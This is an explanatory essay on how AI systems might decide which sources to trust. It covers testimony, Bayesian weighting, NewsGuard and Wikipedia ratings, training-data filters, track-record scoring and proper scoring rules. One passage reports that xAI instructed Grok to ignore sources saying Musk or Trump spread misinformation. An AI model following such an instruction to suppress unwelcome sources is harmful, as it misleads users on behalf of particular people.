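# How an AI can decide which sources to trust without adopting its builders' opinions of them

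## Testimony, reliability and two ways of assigning trust

In philosophy, testimony means anything a person says or writes that someone else takes as a reason to believe something. People who know that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, how old the Earth is, or when they were born almost certainly learned these facts from teachers, books and parents and never checked them. Philosophers argue about how testimony works, but Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that both sides of the main dispute accept that people may need it to know as much as they usually think they do.

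A source is whoever or whatever a claim comes from, such as a person, an outlet, a journal, a website, an institution or another AI. Its reliability is how often its claims of a given kind are true. A source can be more reliable about some kinds of claim than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who report their own taste in music almost perfectly but are much less reliable about politics.

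Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, rely on testimony even more than people do. They learn from huge collections of text that others wrote, and most of what they encounter afterwards is what Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, calls "testimony, not proof". They also pass testimony on. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that already select the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. A model therefore needs a way to decide how much weight to give each expert, outlet and consensus. The obvious way is to adopt the opinions of whoever built it. The alternative is to follow a general procedure that would give the same answer whoever built the model.

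### Hume and Reid

The philosophical argument about when to trust a report goes back to two Scots. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. But he saw no built-in link between a report and the fact. He thought people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports tend to match the facts, and that most people have decent memories, some inclination to truth and a dislike of being caught lying. Trust should therefore rise and fall with experience. Hume says we should trust witnesses less when they contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or protest too violently. An unlikely claim also needs better testimony than a likely one.

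Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are born with a "principle of credulity", a disposition to believe what others tell them. If trust came from reasoning and experience, he argued, it would start weak in children and strengthen as they grew. But small children believe nearly everything, and experience teaches them to hold back. On this view, a listener should trust by default and needs a reason to stop, much as people trust their eyes until something suggests they are mistaken.

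The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a known objection to each position. The objection to Hume is that checking one person's testimony may require relying on someone else's. To learn that Alice is reliable I may need Bill's word, and to learn that Bill is reliable I may need Carly's, until I either return to Alice or need yet another person. Nobody has the time to confirm enough history and medicine in person to avoid this problem. Defenders of Hume answer that one can check a particular speaker on a particular subject, for example by visiting a friend to see whether they really did get a puppy. The objection to Reid is that an automatic right to believe seems to license believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, as long as nothing counts against the post.

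This circularity seems worse for a language model, since most of the checks available to it are more text, though a model with the right tools can also run a calculation or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Reid's presumption fails where an AI most needs help, which is when sources disagree. Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that when two speakers contradict each other, a default right to believe each of them doesn't tell the listener which one to believe. The listener then needs evidence about the speakers.

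### What a report is worth

Probability theory makes the dependence on reliability exact. Write the chance that a claim is true as odds, so that 50% is 1 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds after a report:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much the report should change anyone's odds. If a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no, it affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so its ratio is 4. A listener who starts at odds of 1 to 1 (50%) moves to 4 to 1 (80%). If another source of the same quality investigates independently and agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1 (about 94%).

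The starting probability matters as much as the source. If the claim began at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the same 80% source would raise it only to about 4%, and it would take four independent reports of that quality to make the claim more likely than not. This puts numbers on Hume's point about extraordinary events. By the same rule, a source that affirms everything has a ratio of 1, so its reports give no evidence, however many of them are true.

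Now suppose that the second source simply copies the first. Goldman works this case through with a guru and a devoted follower. For two sources X and Y who both assert a claim, the combined ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by

P(Y agrees if X asserts it and it is true) / P(Y agrees if X asserts it and it is false)

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the listener stays at 80%. Adding a thousand such followers doesn't change this. Someone who repeats only 40% of the guru's claims also contributes a ratio of 1 if they repeat them equally often whether they are true or false, so their agreement leaves the listener at 80% too.

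A second source can also be partly independent. If it copies the first source half the time and otherwise makes its own 80% reliable judgement, it agrees with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which brings the listener's confidence to about 86%. Goldman describes two ways a second source can add support. It can reach its view by a separate route, as a second eyewitness or a second experiment does, or it can start from the first source's reasons and test them carefully enough that it would have noticed a mistake.

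Counting sources can therefore mislead badly. Suppose a guru and ten pure followers take one side of a question with even prior odds, two independent sources take the other, and each of the thirteen is right 80% of the time. The eleven together multiply the odds of their view by only 4, while the two multiply the odds against it by 16, so the majority view has a 20% chance of being right. Listeners rarely know who copied whom, and any method that relies on agreement faces the problem of working this out from the reports alone.

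### Where trust enters an AI system

All of this arithmetic requires reliabilities as inputs. In a language model, they enter in at least three places, and only sometimes as explicit numbers.

Curation comes first, when builders choose a model's training text and decide how heavily each part counts. If they leave out a website, the model is never trained directly on its claims. If they repeat an encyclopedia several times, its version of events has more influence from the start. The effects of these choices are stored in the model's parameters, the many internal numbers that training adjusts, where they are hard to find and even harder to change for a single source.

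In the next stage, training on human ratings, people grade or compare the model's answers, and the builders adjust the model towards the answers the graders preferred. If graders prefer answers that cite a medical journal to answers that cite a tabloid, the model will shift towards favouring the journal, even when the tabloid is right.

Trust also matters in retrieval, when the system fetches documents for the model to use in answering a user's question. A ranking determines which pages come up, a builder may block or favour particular sites, and the model still has to choose between conflicting pages. Trust is easiest to inspect at this stage because the documents are visible and a builder can change the ranking without retraining anything.

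Inherited trust is trust an AI places in a source because its builders, its raters or its training text already favoured that source. An experiment by Loi shows what this can look like. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of one argument about national security and AI, and only the name attached to it changed. The argument averaged 0.639 when attributed to the College Republicans and 0.359 when attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. The two names scored almost alike on a civil-rights argument, so the model was not rating one group lower on every topic. Loi's favoured explanation is that the model gives an argument a lower score when it doesn't fit what the model expects from the supposed author. The experiment can't show where that expectation came from, but the model was given no record of either group's accuracy, so the expectation very probably came from training.

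Procedural trust comes from a general rule that names no source. One simple rule sets a source's reliability to the share of its past yes-or-no claims that turned out true. An outlet that was right 80 times out of 100 gets a likelihood ratio of 4, and one that was right 60 times gets 1.5, whether it is a national newspaper or a one-person newsletter. The two kinds of trust may agree, as when a builder favours a good medical journal and gives it the same weight that its record would earn. They differ when the builder is wrong about the journal or the journal gets worse.

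Loi argues that ignoring sources is itself a policy on whom to trust, and often a poor one, because who is speaking and what they stand to lose by speaking are evidence whenever a listener can't check the claim directly. In terms of Bayes' rule, ignoring sources means giving every speaker the same likelihood ratio.

### Why the builder's identity should not matter

The wish for a result that does not depend on who wrote the program is older than chatbots. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should pursue, roughly, whatever humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He argued that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

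Yudkowsky proposes that programmers test a design by imagining their ideological enemies writing the program and sincerely trying not to ruin the future. The programmers should ask what advice they would give these enemies, then follow it themselves. In the essay's example, al-Qaeda programmers imagine advising an atheistic American Jew. Telling him to study their scripture would be useless because he would never do it, so useful advice has to make sense regardless of who gives it.

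The essay is about goals, and applying its idea to sources is an extension, though I think a small one. A builder who admires a certain newspaper and one who despises it will never agree on a list of good newspapers, but they might agree to score every newspaper on the same settled questions if neither knows the results beforehand. Yudkowsky also argues that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom into a machine's search for leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy". Builders who tune a scoring rule until the outlets they prefer win are doing something similar on a smaller scale.

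The parallel fails in one respect. Yudkowsky wants everyone to count and dislikes weighting people by their wisdom, but sources need unequal weights because some are right more often. The method for setting those weights should still not depend on the builder. Even that is a lot to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and critics of procedural trust likewise object that no procedure is neutral.

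### What a novice has to go on

A procedure also needs evidence. Goldman asks what evidence a novice could use when two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice has no opinions in the field to test them against. Plato raised a version of this problem when he asked whether a layman can tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that might help.

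A novice can't fully assess the experts' arguments, because they rest mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only a specialist can judge. But the novice can still see how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other doesn't respond to the rebuttals, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, since well-coached witnesses have both.

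A novice can also ask how many other experts agree, but followers who simply repeat a guru's view add no independent evidence. Or the novice can ask what third parties think of the two experts, which for Goldman includes degrees and professional licences. These credentials are also a form of agreement, because a certifying body passes people who have mastered the methods it approves and who accept what it takes to be the basic facts. A field may therefore license people who share its mistakes.

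Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published reports on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies paid for. A bias that runs through an entire discipline is much harder for an outsider to see.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. He argues that people can check an expert's past answers and still be novices, because a question only experts can answer at one time may be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2000, almost nobody could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can establish that without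 sharing it. Experts who pass this test can then vouch for others or train them, so a few verified records may support trust in a much wider group.

Goldman acknowledges the limits of judging sources by their track records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how a witness's earlier opinions turned out. An AI system is better placed because it could go through thousands of old claims in an afternoon, but somebody still has to supply the settled answers to check them against.

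Proposals for assigning trust differ over which of this evidence to use and who should handle it. The most traditional lets builders and their raters choose the sources, on the ground that informed people already know a good deal about who is credible. The main alternative scores every source on its track record. A family of algorithms is designed to work without known correct answers, estimating the truth and the sources' reliability together from the pattern of agreement alone. Other designs pay people for honest reports, or give extra weight to claims accepted by groups that normally disagree. Some researchers would rather check the claims and worry less about the sources. Others accept that somebody's judgement will always affect the result, and want the rules published so that anyone can challenge them.

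## The case for builders and raters choosing the sources

The main reason to let builders, or raters they hire, choose the sources is that informed opinion contains a lot of evidence. An editor who has handled news copy for thirty years knows which agencies ring back to check a quotation, which think tanks publish what their donors want to hear, and which journals will print almost anything for a fee. A scoring rule that starts without this knowledge has to build it up slowly, one settled question at a time. A source that is right 60% of the time will still get at least eight out of ten test questions right about one time in six, so a ten-question test often can't distinguish it from a source that is right 80% of the time. A rater can also notice warning signs, such as a hidden owner, before anyone knows whether a site's claims are true.

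Defenders add that people can hold those who choose the sources to account if they know who they are. If a rater marks a newspaper down, the newspaper can ask for reasons, send evidence and complain in public. If a model absorbed the preference from its training text, the newspaper gets no reasons and has nobody to complain to.

### How NewsGuard scores a website

NewsGuard is a New York company whose journalists rate news sites. Steven Brill, who founded Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, started it in 2018. Much of its business comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies looking for information they can trust, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria totaling 100 points.

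| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
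| Names its writers and gives some information about them | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none. It admits this can make scores less precise, but it considers partial marks unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. Some of the tests are concrete. For instance, an established site normally has to have published at least one correction a year to pass the criterion on corrections. NewsGuard labels any site that scores below 60 as unreliable.

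One NewsGuard analyst researches a site and drafts its rating. If the site seems likely to fail on anything, NewsGuard asks it for comment first. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the draft. The published rating names its writer and editors and includes the site's reply, and NewsGuard posts later complaints on its website. The company says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

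NewsGuard also changed its rating of the Daily Mail's site after an executive at the British newspaper objected. It reviewed the site again and decided that the site did not repeatedly publish clearly false content and that its headlines were not deceptive. "We made a mistake and have changed the rating," NewsGuard wrote in a statement that Nieman Lab quoted.

NewsGuard's score adds up points for a site's practices, only some of which concern accuracy, so a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of the site's claims are true. A site that failed the first criterion and passed the rest would score 78, which NewsGuard labels "Generally Credible". If it also failed the second, it would still have 60 points, just enough for "Credible with Exceptions". A careful outlet in a dangerous country loses five points for keeping its reporters' names secret, which NewsGuard calls a weakness of the system. Anyone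 who wanted to use these scores in Bayes' rule would first have to find out how often sites with a given score are right.

### Wikipedia's list

Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia do similar work. Since 2018 they have kept a list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, that sorts the sources they argue about most into five groups: generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (which editors may use only in rare cases) and blacklisted. The editors hold their discussions on a public forum and archive them, so anyone can read the arguments behind a rating. According to the list's instructions, editors should treat it as a summary of those discussions and go back to them when in doubt.

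Wikipedia's editors can rate an outlet differently by period, subject or affiliate, which a single score per outlet would miss. They treat the technology site CNET as reliable until its sale to a marketing company in October 2020, as doubtful for the next two years, and as unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. By 2024 they rated Fox News generally unreliable on science and politics, but did not extend that rating to local Fox stations.

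The ratings also have consequences. One study found that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds.

However, different groups judge the same sources differently. The English Wikipedia's editors banned most uses of the Daily Mail in 2017 and reaffirmed the ban a year later, whereas NewsGuard withdrew its harshest findings about the same website. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which the English Wikipedia deprecates. An AI that relied on Wikipedia's judgments would therefore trust different outlets depending on which language edition its builders had picked.

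### Quality filters on training text

Builders can't rate every page in a training collection by hand, so they automate their judgments of quality. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes a common method, in which builders train a small program, called a classifier, on examples of good text, such as Wikipedia pages, and bad text, such as spam. The classifier then scores new pages, and the builders discard those that look too much like the bad examples. In another method, builders train a small language model on clean text and discard the new pages that the model predicts worst.

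The builders' opinions enter when they choose the examples. The classifier mostly learns from them what good text looks like, and a false article can look just like a true one. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues ran a filter of this sort over American high-school newspapers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and on web pages popular with Reddit users tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's quality scores did not correspond to factual accuracy. This second result seems to me more damaging for a system that is supposed to learn whom to believe.

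Later work has found similar patterns. *Reflections and New Directions* cites 2024 research showing that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics, and it warns that filtering out text a language model predicts poorly removes minority dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in openly available training collections. One known cause is the list of banned words that builders used to clean C4, a popular collection.

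That word list is a harm filter, meant to remove sexual content rather than measure quality. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested it and three other harm filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

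Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't describe web text in general. But it gives some support to the case for human choice, because a person reading these sentences would often have reversed the filters' decisions. However, training collections are far too big for people to read.

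### Fixed weights and closed lists in retrieval

Builders can also apply their opinions in retrieval. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a very simple way to do it. An ordinary retrieval system gives each document a similarity score for how closely its meaning matches the question. They multiplied that score by a fixed weight for the type of source:

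score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is the document and λ(s) is the weight for source type s. Peer-reviewed papers got 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-generated posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. An AI-written post with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.27, while a journal article with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.475. The weights are the researchers' own assumptions about whole classes of source, not values learned from data, although the formula looks like procedural trust because it names no outlet.

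They tested it with ten questions on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to contain false medical claims. For each question, the system fetched fifteen documents by similarity, reordered them by the new score and kept five. The share of those five that were relevant rose from 0.48 to 0.72. In a separate check with four of the questions, weights that differed less between source types gave only a small improvement (0.50 to 0.55), while the original weights and a more extreme set both reached 0.80. The exact weights therefore mattered less than a wide enough gap between them.

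These results are weaker evidence about trust than they appear, because a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whether or not it was accurate. A more direct measure is the share of the 50 places that went to false documents, which fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 on average, or from 16 places to 14. The weights helped on four questions, made no difference on four and made results worse on two. The test was also an easy one, because every false document had an accurate label that carried a low weight.

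NewsGuard has taken a stricter approach with NewsGuard AI, a chatbot released in June 2026 that answers questions about the news using only sources the company has approved. Straight Arrow, a news site among those sources, reported that the chatbot draws on about 12,000 of them, including some 6,000 news websites, along with governments, think tanks and universities. NewsGuard hopes for $400 million a year in revenue and says half will go to publishers. It let the news sites opt out, and only two did.

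The chatbot cites its sources, so a user can see where an answer came from. But NewsGuard would not give Straight Arrow the list of approved outlets, which Brill described as the company's intellectual property, so a user can't tell which outlets were excluded. This secrecy weakens the argument from accountability, and it matters more now that NewsGuard decides which publishers can earn a share of its revenue.

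### Whether the raters agree

If ratings reflected only each rater's prejudices, different raters should disagree a lot. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. The sets came from professional fact-checkers and from organisations including NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, and they used different criteria. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 means that there is no such pattern.

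The five raters with graded scores all put Fox News between 0.48 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. They agreed much less about the left-wing site Common Dreams, which got 0.03 from the fact-checkers and 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check. When Lin and colleagues filled in the missing ratings statistically, a single underlying scale accounted for about 68% of the variation. The researchers suggest that the raters may be picking up real differences in journalistic standards.

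The raters agreed more about how sites ranked than about where to set the cut-off for an unreliable site. NewsGuard's cut-off corresponds to a score of 0.60. About 80% of the sites in the fact-checkers' set fell below it, but only 29% of those in Ad Fontes Media's did, partly because the two had rated different sites. A builder who combined one organisation's scores with another's cut-off could easily ban far more outlets than either intended.

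Agreement of this kind is decent evidence that ratings aren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because raters may share a mistake for the same reason Goldman's guru and his followers do. Most of these raters learned similar ideas about good journalism, and they can read one another's verdicts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the six sets of ratings removes the quirks of each one but keeps any bias they share.

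### Whose politics

Critics say the common bias is political. NewsGuard gave the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to Donald Trump, 20 out of 100. A Newsmax spokesman told the Associated Press that Brill, whom he called a Democratic activist, had founded NewsGuard to cut off conservative outlets' advertising. Brill answered that his only political work had been for a Republican mayor of New York while he was a student, and that he has given no money to politicians. The conservative Media Research Center has published studies arguing that NewsGuard tends to score liberal outlets higher. NewsGuard replies that Fox News has sometimes outscored MSNBC, and that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections.

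That last reply works well for corrections, advertising labels and ownership, but less well for the criterion with the most points, where somebody has to decide which claims are false and which are misleading enough to count.

The dispute became a legal one in May 2025, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers by using shared lists. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already accused NewsGuard of leading boycotts to censor conservative media. In September 2025 the FTC also attached a condition to the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG. The condition barred the new company from agreements that steer advertising based on, among other things, a publisher's "adherence to journalistic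 standards or ethics", which is roughly what NewsGuard sells ratings of. Newsmax and others had asked for tougher wording.

NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. Ferguson rejected the charge in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, pointing out that seventeen such demands were outstanding, so the FTC had not singled NewsGuard out. The FTC withdrew its demand in April, after settling with three more advertising groups. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, a judge then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. Perlman (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* that appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm on 6 October.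 That hearing was the latest known step as of early December 2026. The FTC has meanwhile reached a similar settlement with Havas, so all six of the largest advertising agencies are now under such orders.

None of this shows whether the ratings are accurate, but it complicates the argument from accountability, since a publicly identifiable rater is also easy for a government to pressure. Whatever the FTC's motives, part of its theory applies to AI too. If every large buyer uses the same list, one rater's mistake affects everyone at once, as it would if several AI companies licensed the same ratings.

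Groups other than American conservatives have complained too. In 2024 Wikipedia's editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The editors replied, in effect, that they had judged the group on only one topic. They still rate it generally reliable on extremism in the United States. They have also deprecated sites on both the American left and right, including Occupy Democrats and The Gateway Pundit.

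AI builders with different politics make different choices. In February 2025 users discovered that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. That July, xAI told Grok in published instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, but also to look for sources representing all sides. The instruction about the media works much like a low value of λ for established news, where Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon had simply picked a high one.

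Musk accuses Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and in October 2025 he launched Grokipedia, a rival written by AI. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias soon afterwards and found that Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia as a source.

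Someone who distrusts Wikipedia's editors will not accept their list as proof that Grokipedia chose badly. The Media Research Center's comparison has a similar weakness, because conservative outlets could score lower on average if the raters were biased or if those outlets made more mistakes. Checking the outlets' claims would help show which explanation is right. If Newsmax's stories are false much more often than those of higher-scoring outlets, Newsmax deserves a low score whatever Brill's politics are.

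## The case for track records

People who favour track records would deal with the argument about Newsmax by comparing its accuracy with that of other outlets. They would take questions that all the outlets had answered, check which answers were right, and weight each outlet by its results, whoever owned it.

The main advantage of track records is that they correct mistakes. If a builder wrongly distrusts a small newsletter, it can still gain weight by being right, even if the builder never changes their mind. A famous newspaper that gets worse loses weight without anyone having to admit that they misjudged it. *Design Sketches* (2025), by the research group Forethought, also argues that track records could improve incentives. Pundits who make bold, wrong predictions currently face no consequences and just make new ones, which might change if everyone could see their records.

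Someone still has to write the answer key that sources are checked against. Fixed rules can then set how much weight each source gets, and the best rule depends on the kind of claims the sources make.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest rule divides a source's right answers by its total, but this works badly for short records. A newsletter that got its only checked claim right would score 100% and outrank a news agency that got 80 out of 100. Statisticians avoid this by starting every source with some imaginary results, *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones:

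estimate = (a + right) / (a + b + total)

Statisticians call the imaginary results a Beta prior, after the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used one good and one bad imaginary result to rate sellers in online markets. Under their rule, seven good results and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.80, below the raw share of 0.875. The newsletter gets 2/3 and the news agency 81/102, or about 0.79, so the agency now comes first.

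The same curve shows how much to trust the estimate. The seller with eight results and the agency with a hundred have almost the same score, but the standard deviation is about 0.12 for the seller and 0.04 for the agency.

A source can be right most of the time and still be worthless, like a desert forecaster who predicts a dry day every day. Counting the forecasts separately for dry and wet days exposes this, because the likelihood ratio comes out close to 1.

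Luck is a bigger problem when there are many sources. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and get picked. If 1,000 sources guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets them all right, and Jøsang and Ismail's rule would rate that source at 92%.

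Longer records help, and so does a better choice of *a* and *b*. If the overall results suggest that most sources are guessing, a builder might set both numbers to 50, and the lucky guesser would get only 60/110, or 55%. But the builder has to use the same numbers for every source, because giving a favourite newspaper 80 imaginary right answers would make the AI inherit the builder's trust in it.

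A source's reliability can also change. Jøsang and Ismail let old results fade by multiplying their weight by a fixed number below 1 whenever a new result arrives. Suppose an outlet was right on 90% of its first 1,000 claims but only half of its next 100. A plain count would still put its accuracy at 86%. If each new result reduced the weight of the older ones by 1%, the estimate would fall to about 64%. Wikipedia's editors made a similar adjustment by hand when they rated CNET separately for each period. With a 1% reduction, though, the estimate never rests on more than about 100 claims' worth of evidence, however long the record gets.

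Separate records for separate subjects have a similar cost. A hundred checked claims spread over ten subjects leave only ten for each.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Counting correct predictions ignores the difference between a source that was 60% sure and one that was 99% sure. When sources state probabilities, a score can use them, but some scores reward overstating confidence. Suppose the score is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, and lower is better. A source that believes rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 if it says 70%, but 0.30 if it says 100%.

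Squaring the distance fixes the problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed this for the US Weather Bureau, where he worried that forecasters would predict whatever scored best instead of what they believed. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score in its modern form is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is the outcome. If the source believes the probability is q, the score it expects is

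(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The source can't change the second part, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the source's belief is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 100% gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25, where lower is better. A score is proper if honest reporting always gives the best expected result, as it does here.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the source gave to what happened, with the sign reversed to make it a penalty. A source that gave 70% to the right answer gets a penalty of 0.36, one that gave it 1% gets 4.6, and one that called it impossible gets an infinite penalty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

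The Brier score also splits into parts that explain why a source did well or badly. To do this, group the forecasts by the probability stated, then compare each group with what happened:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share f of the events happened, uncertainty is f(1 − f), which is largest when f is one half. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share f, so it measures how well the source separates events that happen from events that don't.

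Here are two invented sources that answered the same 100 questions, half of which turned out to be true:

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stated for 50 of the questions | 60% | 95% |
| Share of those that were true | 60% | 80% |
| Probability stated for the other 50 | 40% | 5% |
| Share of those that were true | 40% | 20% |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0225 |
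| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.1825 |
| Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Source A is perfectly calibrated but predicts barely better than a coin toss, so Source B is much more useful despite being overconfident. A listener who knew B's record could read its 95% as 80% and its 5% as 20%, which would bring the Brier score down to 0.16. Zhu and Ebert, two weather scientists, point out that statistics can correct poor calibration afterwards but can't supply missing resolution. An AI that ranked sources on calibration alone would wrongly pick A. The choice of score matters too. If B had said 99% and 1% instead, the logarithmic penalty would have put A first, while the Brier score would still have favoured B.

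Brier's data show why this kind of correction is useful. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more.

These scores only work if the source states a probability and a clear event, and most sources don't. A columnist who writes that the central bank "will probably cut rates soon" has given neither. Forethought's best guess is to score such a claim under each plausible reading and take a weighted average. Suppose "probably" means 70%, "soon" could equally well mean three months or six, and the cut comes in the fifth month. The claim scores 0.49 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second, for an average of 0.29. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 the columnist would have got for saying 50%, so being vague didn't help in this case. But whoever weights the readings has some influence over the score.

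Sources also choose which questions to answer. Someone who gives the local average as the chance of rain every day will score 0.09 in a place where it rains one day in ten, and 0.25 where it rains one day in two. The person in the dry place looks much better than Source B without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores can be compared directly only if the sources answered the same questions. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that tournaments whose events happen at different rates cannot be compared fairly.

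One partial remedy is to compare each source with a common baseline on the questions it did answer. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) do this in a public contest for AI forecasters run by their company, Devnull. Their baseline is the price on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. If the market puts an event at 60%, an AI says 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the AI's is 0.04, so the AI gains 0.12. An AI that copies the market gains nothing. The contest also sets the questions, so an AI can't answer only the easy ones in a round. But newspapers and pundits choose their own subjects, and many of their claims have no market price to compare with.

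A proper score can also stop encouraging honesty, depending on how people use it. MacKay has competed in football prediction tournaments run by his department at the University of York. He points out that when only the winner gets a prize, someone in second place near the end has a reason to exaggerate. While leading the first tournament, he gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his position. An AI that ignored every source below a fixed score would create a similar problem, because sources just under the line would gain from gambling. Weights that change gradually with the score reduce this temptation.

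### The Hedge algorithm

Once an AI has scored its sources, it needs a way to turn the scores into weights. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) starts with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He doesn't know which friend will do best, so he divides his money according to how they have been doing. He wants to finish the season almost as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend from the start.

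Their algorithm, Hedge, works like this when the friends are sources and the bets are forecasts:

1. Give each of the N sources the same weight.
2. For each new question, average the sources' probabilities according to their weights, and use the result as the answer.
3. When the truth is known, give every source a loss between 0 and 1, such as its Brier score.
4. Multiply each source's weight by exp(−η × loss), then move on to the next question.

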